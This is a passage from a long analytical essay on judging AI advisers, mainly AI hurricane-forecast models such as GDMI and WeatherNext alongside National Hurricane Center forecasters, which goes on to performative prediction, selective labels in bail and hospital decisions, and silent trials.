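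A forecast with larger average errors can still home in on the outcome faster. The average covers every lead time and the storm's whole life, most of it over open ocean, whereas Franklin's plots show the forecasts for the few days when Lowell threatened Hawaii. Emergency managers on Kauai would care more about the plots.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from only one storm, Lowell, and Franklin gave no figure for the consistency of either forecast. "Homed in" is his reading of a chart, and someone else might read it differently, particularly because a jumpy forecast can be close to the truth in one cycle and far from it in the next.

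### Is steadiness worth some extra error?

According to Lowry, NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Its forecasters want to see whether a shift in the models is a trend before they follow it fully.

The forecast error depends on how often shifts in the guidance turn out to be real. Suppose every forecast has agreed on a track, and then the guidance jumps 60 miles east. A forecaster who follows the guidance moves the forecast the full 60 miles at once, while a cautious one moves it half of the remaining distance in each cycle. The guidance stays on the new track if the shift is real and returns to the old, correct track in the next cycle if it isn't.

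| Error in miles | 1st cycle | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the guidance, real shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the guidance, blip | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cautious, either case | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 56 |

Judged by total error, caution is better only if at least 94% of such shifts are blips. If large errors do disproportionate harm, caution compares far better. With squared errors, the cautious forecaster's total is about 1,195 and the follower's is 3,600 after a blip, so caution is better once a third of the shifts are blips. Whether NHC's practice is sensible therefore depends on two things missing from its error tables: how often a large shift in the guidance reverses, and how much worse one big miss is for the public than several small ones.

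A good argument against any smoothing is that it makes changes in the forecast predictable. If the official forecast has moved east four times in a row because the forecaster is catching up with the models, readers can guess that the fifth move will be east too. They could improve on the forecast by anticipating that move, so it isn't the best available estimate. A county that wants a steadier forecast can also wait for two forecasts in a row to agree before it acts, but it can't recover a shift that NHC has held back.

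That argument works for a county with its own meteorologist. Most people see one line on a map, and if every county smoothed the forecast itself, neighbouring counties could give contradictory orders on the same afternoon. Having one office do the smoothing for everyone has some value.

NHC used to raise its intensity forecasts cautiously, in steps, as a storm strengthened. KSL reports that this often left the official forecast lagging behind the storm's actual intensity. NHC has since abandoned that approach, and it forecast early that Melissa and Isaias would become powerful hurricanes. Stepped forecasts are easy to follow, but people who prepare for a Category 1 hurricane and hear on the last day that it will be a Category 4 have lost time they needed to prepare for the stronger storm.

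The habit seems to persist in track forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on the morning of 7 October, two and a half days before landfall, NHC moved its track for Isaias east but kept it west of both GDMI and HCCA. Moving it all the way to the models' tracks would probably have been better, given where Isaias came ashore. If the guidance had shifted back towards Louisiana that evening, the smaller move would have looked wise.

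A forecaster can do better than a fixed rule, such as averaging the last two model runs, by asking why the guidance moved. In a discussion of Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm, the National Hurricane Center noted that the guidance was shifting south, which made sense because winds lower in the atmosphere would increasingly steer the storm as it decayed. The forecaster moved the official track south as well and put it closest to DeepMind's ensemble mean. A shift with a physical explanation is less likely to be a blip, but judging whether a particular shift makes sense is harder to automate than averaging runs.

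### From a position to a warning

People need to know more than the position of a storm's centre. Isaias brought more than a foot of rain to parts of the Panhandle and southeastern Alabama, and officials reported deaths as far away as South Carolina. Brennan told KJZZ that his forecasters use their expertise to translate the forecast into hazards, and that the public should watch those hazards.

Dan Brown goes further in The Straits Times, arguing that AI makes the specialist "more important than ever". He says an algorithm can give the probability of a track but doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. That is true of GDMI, which receives those measurements only through ECMWF's analysis. His point applies to today's systems, but a developer could build one that uses the data directly.

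Hogsett believes that lives and property would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the tools and communicate a coherent message. He may well be right, but NHC's error tables can't confirm it. Testing it would mean checking whether warnings covered the places that later had dangerous winds or flooding, how much notice people there had, and whether they understood the message well enough to act. It would also need a comparison, such as warnings a computer drew up from the same guidance. Forecasters say that much of what they contribute is in warning people and communicating the danger, which is measured much less thoroughly than their track errors.

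### Measuring what advice contributes

To measure an adviser's value, an evaluator needs to score the person's decision without the advice, the decision with it, and the advice by itself, all on the same cases.

- Contribution of the advice = error without advice − error with advice
- Contribution of the person = error of the advice alone − error with advice

For 72-hour Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, with GDMI as the advice, the human forecasters' contribution was −15 nautical miles. The contribution of the advice is unknown because nobody recorded what the same forecasters would have predicted without GDMI.

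Comparing 2025 with earlier seasons is a poor way to measure how much AI guidance helped. In the Atlantic, the official 72-hour forecast error was 5% lower in 2025 than its 2020 to 2024 average, and the storms were about equally hard to forecast by the National Hurricane Center's baseline. In the eastern Pacific, the error was 32% lower, and the storms were about 12% easier. AI guidance may account for some of the improvement, but the physics-based models also changed over those years, and there is no obvious reason AI would help so much more in one ocean than in the other.

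A cleaner method is to ask forecasters for a forecast before they see the AI guidance and another one afterwards. The two forecasts also show how much weight they gave it:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

If a forecaster first expects 100 knots, sees an AI forecast of 130 and settles on 115, the forecaster has given the AI forecast a weight of 0.5. Over many cases, an evaluator can compare the weights forecasters use with the weights that would have given the smallest errors.

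### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following advice where one's own judgment would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was better than one's own judgment. Suppose a forecaster and an AI model disagree in 100 cases, and the forecaster has to choose one forecast or the other:

| | Follows the model | Keeps own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Model was closer (70 cases) | 56 | 14 (under-reliance) |
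| Forecaster was closer (30 cases) | 18 (over-reliance) | 12 |

This forecaster has some sense of when the model is wrong, following it in 80% of the 70 cases where it was closer and in only 60% of the other 30. The final choice is the better one in 56 + 12 = 68 cases, two fewer than if the forecaster had always followed the model. To improve on the model, the forecaster has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it, and they were right in only 12 out of 26.

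A single bad outcome doesn't prove over-reliance, since it can be sensible to follow an adviser that turns out to be wrong. Reliance has to be judged over many cases. By that standard, and with hindsight, NHC under-relied on GDMI for Atlantic tracks in 2025, though it had good reason at the time to be cautious about a model in its first season. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were right not to follow GDMI on intensity. The five-day track gap of up to 30% in 2026 is harder to excuse because they had a full season of results by then, although part of the gap may come from keeping forecasts steady.

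The opposite risk, that forecasters come to copy GDMI, will grow as its reputation does. The official forecast would then fail whenever GDMI fails, and its average errors may be very low until that happens. NHC could watch for this by measuring each year how closely its errors follow GDMI's.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Controlled experiments give some reason to expect what happened with Atlantic tracks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

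Two of the experiments show how it can go either way:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. This is probably because someone who knows birds can tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who can barely spot a fake review has no good basis for overruling it. The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to choose between options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average, which is a reason to doubt that forecasters will use GDMI much better once researchers can explain it.

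NHC's 2025 results follow a similar pattern. Its forecasters did worse than GDMI on track, where GDMI was strongest, but better on eastern Pacific intensity, where they had other good guidance and a strong record of their own.

The comparison is limited because many of the experiments gave people a short task and one AI system, often with little chance to learn where it failed. Hurricane forecasters are specialists who weigh dozens of models and find out within days how each one did. That feedback ought to help them learn when to overrule GDMI, but confirming this would take an experiment on forecasters. NHC's testbed could run one using past storms that the participants don't recognise, collecting each participant's forecast before and after they see the AI guidance.

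## Keeping the track record valid when models change

Forecasters trust a model because of its record, but that record covers only the version that produced it. AI versions change quickly. Google lists four generations of its global weather model between November 2023 and August 2026, a new one every eleven months on average. NHC prefers to compare models over three hurricane seasons, but none of Google's generations has been the newest for even two full seasons.

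Physics-based models change too. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), NOAA planned to replace version 16 of the GFS with version 17 in October 2026, after the model's worst year for hurricanes in more than two decades. But an upgrade usually leaves most of a physics-based model's equations in place, whereas retraining can alter every number in a neural network. This makes it harder for meteorologists to guess which old faults remain after retraining.

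A model can also change without changing its name. The code GDMI stayed the same when Google DeepMind replaced the tracker in September 2025. Local 10 published figures for that season from NOAA and Mark DeMaria in which DeepMind's ensemble was the best predictor of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but weak at shorter lead times. The figures mix forecasts from both trackers, so they may not describe performance with either one.

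### What an old record is worth

Old results still carry some information, because a new version usually resembles the last one. How much they carry depends on how far the average error tends to move between versions. Suppose individual errors vary around their average by s, the old version has n independent cases, and the averages of successive versions typically differ by d. The old record is then worth about this many cases from the new version:

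s² / (s²/n + d²)

With s = 70 nautical miles, the results are:

| Typical difference between versions (d) | Worth of 15 old cases | Worth of an unlimited old record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 14 | 196 |
| 20 nautical miles | 7 | 12 |
| 40 nautical miles | 2.5 | 3 |

If versions typically differ by 20 miles, even decades of results from the old version provide only as much evidence as about 12 cases from the new one. The typical difference, d, is itself a guess for a model that has changed only a few times. Agencies therefore need evidence about the new version, or a way to stop the old one from changing.

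### Frozen versions

The simplest remedy is to keep one version for at least a whole season, so that all the season's results describe the same model. NHC's baselines are an extreme case. CLIPER5 can still serve as a fixed standard of comparison because its equations were derived from storms up to 2004.

Freezing a forecasting system means going without improvements. The new tracker arrived a month before Melissa and seemed to improve DeepMind's forecasts of that storm, so withholding it to keep the 2025 statistics consistent would have been hard to defend.

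A user can also freeze only what it controls. Google's *Release notes* (2026) record that on 29 July 2026 the company deprecated the forecast datasets of its two oldest models and moved active users to newer ones. The networks remain available, but an agency that wanted forecasts from the old models would have to run them on its own computers.

A compromise is to freeze the training procedure instead of the network. Alet and colleagues did this when they retrained WeatherNext Cyclones for each test year. Their results for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from different networks trained by the same procedure, so good results in all three years are evidence about the procedure, and therefore about the network it will produce next year.

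That evidence weakens once the procedure changes, as it did for Google's next model. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger network that uses a finer grid for surface weather and takes in satellite images as well as an analysis. The model has two separately trained networks instead of four, and switches off random parts of them during a forecast to keep the ensemble's spread wide enough.

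### Reruns of past seasons

Running a new version of the model on past storms can produce years of results in weeks. But the test years have to be outside the training data, and each retraining adds the most recent years to that data.

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on weather from 2024, using a network trained on data up to the end of 2023. The network Google runs was trained on data up to 30 June 2026. No earlier season can test it fairly, so its own track record can begin only in July 2026. Most of the published scores belong to an earlier network with much the same design.

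Google offers past WeatherNext 3 forecasts from 2026 for evaluation and is adding forecasts from 2024 and 2025. If the current network produced them, most would cover weather it had trained on, so they would look better than live forecasts. Users need to know the training cut-off of the model behind every set of past forecasts. WeatherNext Cyclones is easier to check because Google DeepMind released separate versions trained through 2022, 2023 and 2024, and anyone can test each version on the following year.

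### ECMWF's correction for cyclone intensity

ECMWF used reruns to correct forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, without changing the model itself. AIFS forecasts hurricane tracks well but makes storms far too weak. Maier-Gerber and colleagues built a second system, AIFS-TC, that predicts the error in AIFS's intensity forecast and corrects it. One part of AIFS-TC applies decision trees to summary measures, such as the storm's predicted position and strength. The other is a neural network that uses the forecast winds, temperature and humidity around the storm.

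The researchers trained the correction on cyclones from 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on rapid intensification, and tested it on 2025:

| Maximum wind, 2025 storms worldwide | AIFS alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | almost −29 knots | about −2 knots |
| Average error | about 33 knots (calculated) | about 11 knots |
| Average error in rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

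Most of the original error was bias. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would have removed the bias on average, but forecasts for rapidly intensifying storms would still have been about 40 knots too low. The correction had to identify which storms needed a larger increase. It still underestimated the peaks of some of them, as did the other systems in the comparison.

The corrected forecasts' average error was statistically indistinguishable from that of WeatherNext Cyclones, and both were close to NHC's official forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. A modest difference could easily go undetected in one season, so the systems may not be equally good. The result also comes from a rerun, and ECMWF has yet to run the correction in real time or stress-test it with forecasters from its member states.

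ECMWF's archive of AIFS forecasts goes back only to February 2024, so most of the forecasts used to train the correction must also be reruns. If AIFS had itself trained on some of the years they cover, its errors in those years would be smaller than on new storms, and the correction would be too weak. The remaining bias of −2 knots in 2025 suggests that any such effect was small.

The correction's main limit is that ECMWF built it on the single AIFS forecast, while forecasters rely more on ensembles. ECMWF tried a prototype on the ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, but has not yet trained a correction specifically for the ensemble, which may have a different bias. If the ensemble's members were only 15 knots too weak, a 27-knot correction would make them 12 knots too strong.

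A correction can give a good ensemble mean but too little spread. If a storm could plausibly reach either 90 or 130 knots, for example, moving every member to about 110 hides the chance of 130. Local 10 advised readers to stay wary of weak intensity forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensembles for the rest of the 2026 season.

Upgrading AIFS could also make the correction less accurate, because the correction was trained on the old version's errors. ECMWF would need to rerun the new version on past storms and retrain the correction. Keeping the two systems separate makes this easier, since ECMWF can retrain the correction without changing the global model.

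### Running two versions side by side

Reruns can't show whether a new version arrives on time or copes with live data. Running it beside the old one can, and comparing them on the same storms also needs far fewer cases than comparing one version's season with another's. The number of independent cases it takes for a real difference to reach twice its standard error is:

cases = (2 × spread of the differences / average difference)²

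Suppose each version's errors have a standard deviation of 70 nautical miles and the new version's average error is 10 miles smaller. If the two versions forecast different storms, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of √(70² + 70²), or 99 miles, and detecting the improvement takes about 390 cases from each. On the same storms, two versions of one model share much of their error. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 31 miles and about 40 cases are enough.

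WeatherNext 3 is at this stage. Google launched it on 31 August 2026 and still calls it experimental. By 10 September, Google's Weather Lab website was showing its 64 forecasts for the Pacific storms Lowell and Norbert, according to Local 10, while NHC's forecasters kept using GDMI. Rasp and colleagues report substantially better cyclone forecasts than the earlier model's, but the launch came halfway through the hurricane season. The Atlantic had no named storms on 10 September, the usual peak, and is unlikely to provide forty independent cases in the rest of 2026.

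Outsiders can follow such trials through Google's Weather Lab, where anyone can download experimental cyclone forecasts from about 2023 onwards, paired with the observed tracks. Google DeepMind (2025) launched the site with more than two years of past forecasts so that experts could evaluate its models. Forecasts for dates before a model first ran live are reruns, and users should score them separately.

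### Change logs

A model's track record is valid only if users know when the model changed. A useful log gives the first forecast affected, what changed (the network, the tracker, the inputs or the number of ensemble members) and the date the training data end. Forecasters can then split a season's scores where the model changed.

Google's public log covers its main releases but omits the tracker introduced on 25 September 2025 and the increase from 50 forecasts to 1,000. Both changes matter to hurricane forecasters, and someone relying on the log would treat the 2025 record as that of one unchanged system.

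NHC could reduce the problem by adding a version number to the code GDMI. The current code is convenient for a forecaster in a hurry, but archives would be much easier to use if forecasts from different versions had different names.

### When the inputs change

A frozen network can still perform differently if its inputs change. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced cycle 50r1, a new version of its forecasting system, which also produces the analysis that GDMI starts from. ECMWF can test its own physics-based model and analysis together before an upgrade. But Google's network is a separate product trained on older analyses, so even an improved analysis can contain patterns that are unfamiliar to it.

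ECMWF made experimental output from the new cycle available from 20 January, sixteen weeks before the switch. Rasp and colleagues used it to train WeatherNext 3 on as much data from the new cycle as possible, about five months' worth by the end of June. The 2025 version of WeatherNext Cyclones was trained only on data through 2024, which included none from the new cycle. GDMI still had the lowest track errors in James Franklin's figures for 2026, so the change evidently didn't harm its track forecasts much, but those figures can't show whether it would have done better with the old analysis.

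Lost observations are harder to notice. If a satellite fails or an aircraft can't fly, the system that produces the analysis relies more on the previous forecast, but the resulting map looks just as complete. An AI model that starts from the map alone can't distinguish the measured parts from the estimated ones.

WeatherNext 3 depends somewhat less on the analysis because it also takes in satellite images every hour. But these images are a mosaic from several satellites, so losing one satellite could leave a gap over a whole ocean. Developers can rerun past forecasts without an input to estimate how much losing it would reduce accuracy.

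Late data are the most common failure. At 1400 UTC, WeatherNext 3 has satellite images from 1300, but the latest analysis is from 0600. It therefore starts from ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, which is valid at 0800. When GDMI is late, NHC can fall back on an older run. Since Cangialosi and colleagues score older and newer runs together, a period of late deliveries can make an unchanged model look less accurate.

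Forecasting centres monitor their inputs by counting the observations that arrive for each analysis and comparing their values with the previous short forecast. A sudden drop in the count or a jump in the average difference points to a broken instrument or a processing fault. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) also charts how often each model was available to its forecasters during the season.

Faults that get past these checks show up only in forecast errors, and hurricane forecast errors accumulate slowly. Global one-day forecasts of pressure and wind can be scored every day, so they will usually reveal a bad analysis sooner. They won't reveal a fault in a cyclone tracker, because the tracker doesn't affect the rest of the forecast.

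Comparing models helps locate a fault. GDMI and ECMWF's physics-based model start from the same analysis, and the GFS starts from a different one. If the first two get worse but the GFS doesn't, the analysis is the first thing to check. If only GDMI gets worse, the likely causes are its network, its tracker or its delivery. If all three models and CLIPER5 get worse, the storms have probably become harder to forecast.

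### Who does the checking

Many of the people best placed to judge WeatherNext Cyclones have worked with its developers. Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote NHC's 2025 verification report with two others, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the model with Alet and colleagues. The paper's other co-authors include Wallace Hogsett, who has explained NHC's use of AI to the public; James Franklin, who supplied the 2026 scores; Mark DeMaria; and two scientists from the Met Office.

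This leaves little room to distort the averages, because the scoring rules are older than GDMI and outsiders can check the errors on the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page against the public best tracks. Judgment mainly affects how the report is worded and how the best track is smoothed. The smoothing is too slight to explain GDMI's 15-mile advantage at 72 hours in the Atlantic.

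The authors also have conflicting interests. They have reason to want the partnership with Google to succeed, but GDMI beat NHC's own forecast. If the report's description of GDMI as "slightly" better was biased at all, it was biased against Google.

Some evidence comes from people outside the partnership. One referee of the *Nature* paper had evaluated the model's live forecasts in separate research and found its probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification better than those of existing models. The referee gave no figures in the *Peer Review File*, but noted that live forecasts are a much harder test than the usual machine-learning evaluation. ECMWF's test of its own intensity correction is more informative, because its researchers had no reason to favor Google's model and found it as accurate as their corrected forecasts.

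The same referee objected that the code supplied for review lacked the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers fitted in training. Google DeepMind released the code and weights on 6 August 2026, so other researchers can now rerun the model. The computation is manageable, since one six-hour step takes about 96 seconds on an ordinary processor with roughly 50 GB of memory, according to the model card on Hugging Face. A five-day forecast of 20 steps would take about half an hour, and an ensemble of 50 such forecasts a little over a day.

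Rerunning the model can expose a mistake in the published scores, but only an archive of the live forecasts can establish what forecasters received in 2025 and when. Google's list of open models doesn't include WeatherNext 3, so outsiders can examine the older model more closely than its likely successor. For continuing checks on live forecasts, Google refers users to Brightband, a company that independently tracks AI and physics-based systems.

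A forecasting centre can also check its forecasts against other centres' data, as the Met Office does with storm positions. NHC can't easily do this because it is the responsible warning centre for the storms it forecasts.

### Exchanging scores between countries

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, has long had rules for comparing the national centres' global models. Each centre calculates a standard set of scores and sends them monthly to a lead centre, which is ECMWF for single forecasts and the Japan Meteorological Agency for ensembles. The rules specify the regions and the grid. They also require centres to compare forecasts with weather-balloon measurements as well as with analyses, which limits the advantage a model gets from being scored against its own centre's analysis.

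These exchanges make it easier to spot a model that has become worse after an upgrade, because its scores fall behind those of other centres for the same month. But each centre calculates its own scores, most of the scores describe large-scale weather, and private developers such as Google do not have to take part.

The Japan Meteorological Agency has compared cyclone tracks from global models since 1991 for a working group that WMO co-sponsors. The agency applies the same tracking program to every model's output, so a centre can't improve its score by changing its tracker. The working group has also set up the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project to compare physics-based, AI and hybrid models on a common set of forecasts.

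A common tracker is better for comparing storm tracks than for comparing intensity. WeatherNext Cyclones gets its wind speeds from a separate cyclone output, so a tracker that reads only the forecast atmosphere would miss them and make the model's storms look much weaker than the ones forecasters see.

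## When acting on advice changes or hides the outcome

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to verify. The forecast has no effect on where the storm goes, the outcome is known within five days, and satellites observe every storm whether or not anyone predicted it. In the Atlantic alone, NHC can score a couple of hundred short-range forecasts each season.

*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) contrasts prediction in astronomy, which only describes nature, with prediction in the social world, which can change the outcome it predicts. NHC's forecasts are like those in astronomy only because they are about the storm. If NHC predicted deaths instead, even a sound forecast would prompt people to leave, and fewer would die than it predicted.

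Most advisers lack at least one of these advantages, and the error scores that work for hurricanes can then mislead badly.

### Outcomes that the advice changes

Suppose a hospital's alarm flags 100 of its 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment saves 30 of those 40:

| | Nobody acts on the alarm | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
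|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of alarms that come true | 40% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |

The alarm prevented 30 of 50 deteriorations, yet both its scores fell. A useless alarm could produce the same record. If only 10 of the flagged patients had been at risk and the treatment did nothing, 10 of 100 would still have deteriorated. The hospital can't tell from these outcomes whether to keep the alarm or switch it off.

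Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The hospital's alarm makes self-defeating predictions, but predictions can also be self-fulfilling. The paper's example is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and so makes default more likely.

Suppose a group of applicants defaults 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 20% of the time at a high one. A bank will be perfectly calibrated whether it predicts 10% and charges the low rate or predicts 20% and charges the high rate, but the second choice causes twice as many defaults. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however the predictions influence events, but shows that the accurate predictions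 are often undesirable. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an adviser gives good advice when its predictions help bring about the outcomes.

Proper scoring rules lose their main virtue as well. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this kind of influence with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With made-up numbers, let the chance be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%:

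| Predicted chance of heads | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

Only the forecast of 75% matches the chance of heads it produces. But a forecast of 83% gets a better (lower) score, because the exaggeration makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An adviser can reduce its error without knowing more about the world, by pushing people towards more predictable outcomes.

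In the paper's terms, 75% is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best prediction for the outcomes that follow from using it. The forecast of 83% is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest performative risk:

performative risk of model θ = expected loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ. In ordinary verification, D is the same for every model, so evaluators can score two models on the same storms. With performative advice, D depends on the model, so each model is scored on cases that its own advice helped produce.

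When a model's scores drop, the usual response is to retrain it on the new outcomes, which can make matters worse. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk of deteriorating is above 20%, and a certain kind of patient has a 40% risk if untreated and 10% if treated. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients and 10% deteriorate. After retraining, the model predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating them and 40% deteriorate. The next model predicts 40% again. Perdomo and colleagues describe an abstract version of this cycle and prove that, for suitably well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining converges if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the outcomes. A strict treatment threshold violates that condition, because moving a prediction from 19% to 21% changes whether the patient is treated.

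The hospital can avoid the cycle by predicting something that treatment doesn't alter, such as each patient's risk without it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for statins, which lower cholesterol. For one example patient at a follow-up visit, it estimates a cardiovascular risk of about 17.7% if the patient had never started the drug. If the statin improved the patient's risk factors as expected, the estimate is 13.3%, or 12.4% in a version that assumes the drug also protects the patient directly. Separate estimates are more useful to a doctor than a single blended risk, but they are harder to verify because the patient either took the drug or didn't, and only the outcome of what actually happened can be observed.

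### Outcomes that the decision hides

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. The court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant, so nobody learns whether keeping a defendant in jail was necessary. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

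If judges release 60 of 100 defendants who look alike on paper, and 12 of the 60 commit a crime, we still don't know how many of the other 40 would have done so. Their rate may be higher than the 20% among those released, because judges see things that the file leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and may have jailed the more dangerous people. Without an assumption about the jailed defendants, we can only conclude that between 12 and 52 of the 100 would have committed a crime if the judges had released everyone.

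Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, get round this with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the most lenient judge, who released, say, 90 of 100 defendants.
2. Use the algorithm to rank those 90 by risk, and remove the riskiest until only 70 remain, the number that a stricter judge released from another 100.
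3. Compare the crimes committed by the algorithm's 70 with those committed by the stricter judge's 70.

If 8 of the 70 people the algorithm picked for release committed a crime, compared with 12 of the judge's 70, the algorithm chose better at the same release rate. We don't have to guess any hidden outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm chose from.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges had similar defendants, so the court has to assign cases more or less at random. The method also requires a lenient judge with plenty of cases, and it can't test release rates higher than that judge's. It counts the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed as jailed, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. It therefore tests the algorithm combined with a lenient judge, and the results may differ from those of the algorithm alone.

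*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. No court had tried the policy. Applied to a whole court, the policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so part of the estimate rests on behaviour that nobody observed.

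The researchers also point out that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. They found that violent crime fell too and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time, which addresses two of the most likely concerns but not all of them. For example, a judge who jails a low-risk defendant to protect a witness would look like a bad forecaster in this analysis.

Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors decide who gets a diagnostic test. Untested patients are often recorded as healthy. If doctors test one group of patients less often, an algorithm that wrongly rates that group as low-risk will match the records and score well.

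Decision-makers can uncover some hidden outcomes by occasionally accepting cases they would otherwise reject. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* works out how often this is worthwhile, weighing the losses incurred while learning against later benefits. In a simplified case that ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A lender following it would approve some doubtful loans early on, see who repays, and become more selective later. A bank can absorb the losses from those loans, but in bail decisions the harm would fall on the victims of any crimes committed by the people released.

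### Rare and late outcomes

Some failures are so rare that an adviser may go years without one. How much does a clean record prove? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
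|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An adviser that has handled 1,000 cases without a fatal mistake may still make one in every 333. With one failure in n cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

The upper bound on the failure rate holds only if the trials are independent and someone notices every failure. Cases from one hospital are correlated, as are successive forecasts for one hurricane, so a thousand of them count as fewer than a thousand independent trials. If reviewers catch only one failure in five, the bound is five times as high, and 1,000 cases with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. The bound also doesn't cover situations that never arose during the trials.

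Outcomes can also arrive too late to help evaluate the current model. If it takes five years to find out whether advice was good, and developers replace the model every eleven months, as Google has done with its weather models, the results will apply to a model about five generations old.

Evaluators therefore look for evidence that comes sooner or more often, such as near misses. Suppose an adviser recommends a dangerous dose 200 times a year and pharmacists stop all but 1% of such errors. The hospital can estimate that about two patients a year will receive a dangerous dose, without waiting for that to happen. The estimate assumes that pharmacists catch every kind of error equally well. If the adviser's worst mistakes are also its most plausible, more of them will get through. A rise in reported near misses can also reflect better reporting rather than more errors.

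Simulation can produce thousands of rare cases on demand. It is good at finding faults, because one failure in a realistic simulation is enough to show that something is wrong, but it is much weaker as proof of safety. Ten thousand runs without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate inside the simulator. The failure rate in real use depends on how often each situation occurs and on what the designers forgot to include.

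A proxy is a measurable outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as a blood test for later disease or an arrest for a crime. Proxies are available early and in large numbers, but scoring advisers against them can favour the wrong one. For example, if two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom commit an offence, but police patrol one more heavily, they might arrest 60 offenders there and 20 in the other. An algorithm that uses people's addresses will predict arrest rates of 6% and 2%, which will match the arrest records exactly. Those figures are wrong as predictions of crime, because the offence rate is 10% in both neighbourhoods. An algorithm without the addresses would predict 4% for everyone and score worse against arrests, although it would correctly treat the two neighbourhoods alike.

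*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives an example in which extra data make a risk algorithm better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, contrary to the widely shared view that extra data can't make such an algorithm worse. More arrest records wouldn't expose the mistake, because they would all come from the same uneven policing.

### Recording advice without showing it

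A prediction that nobody sees changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad when it says that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. In silent evaluation, the adviser therefore runs on live cases and stores its advice without showing it to anyone, and evaluators later compare the advice with what happened.

Weather agencies do something similar when they run a new model beside the old ones, which has few drawbacks for them. In the hospital example, a silent trial would show that 40% of the alarms were correct, but 30 patients whom treatment could have saved would deteriorate while the alarm stayed silent. The trial is justified because nobody knows beforehand whether the alarm works. Still, the hospital needs to decide in advance how long the trial should last and what to do if the system flags someone in immediate danger.

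A silent trial also leaves ordinary care in place, which can prevent the outcomes the alarm predicts. If doctors would have spotted and saved 20 of the 40 patients without the alarm, only 20 of the 100 silent alarms would come true. The trial can't show whether doctors would have acted on the alarm or whether their actions would have helped. It doesn't solve the problem of selective labels either, because a judge who never sees the algorithm's advice still jails people, and we can't observe what they would have done if released.

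### Randomising who gets the advice

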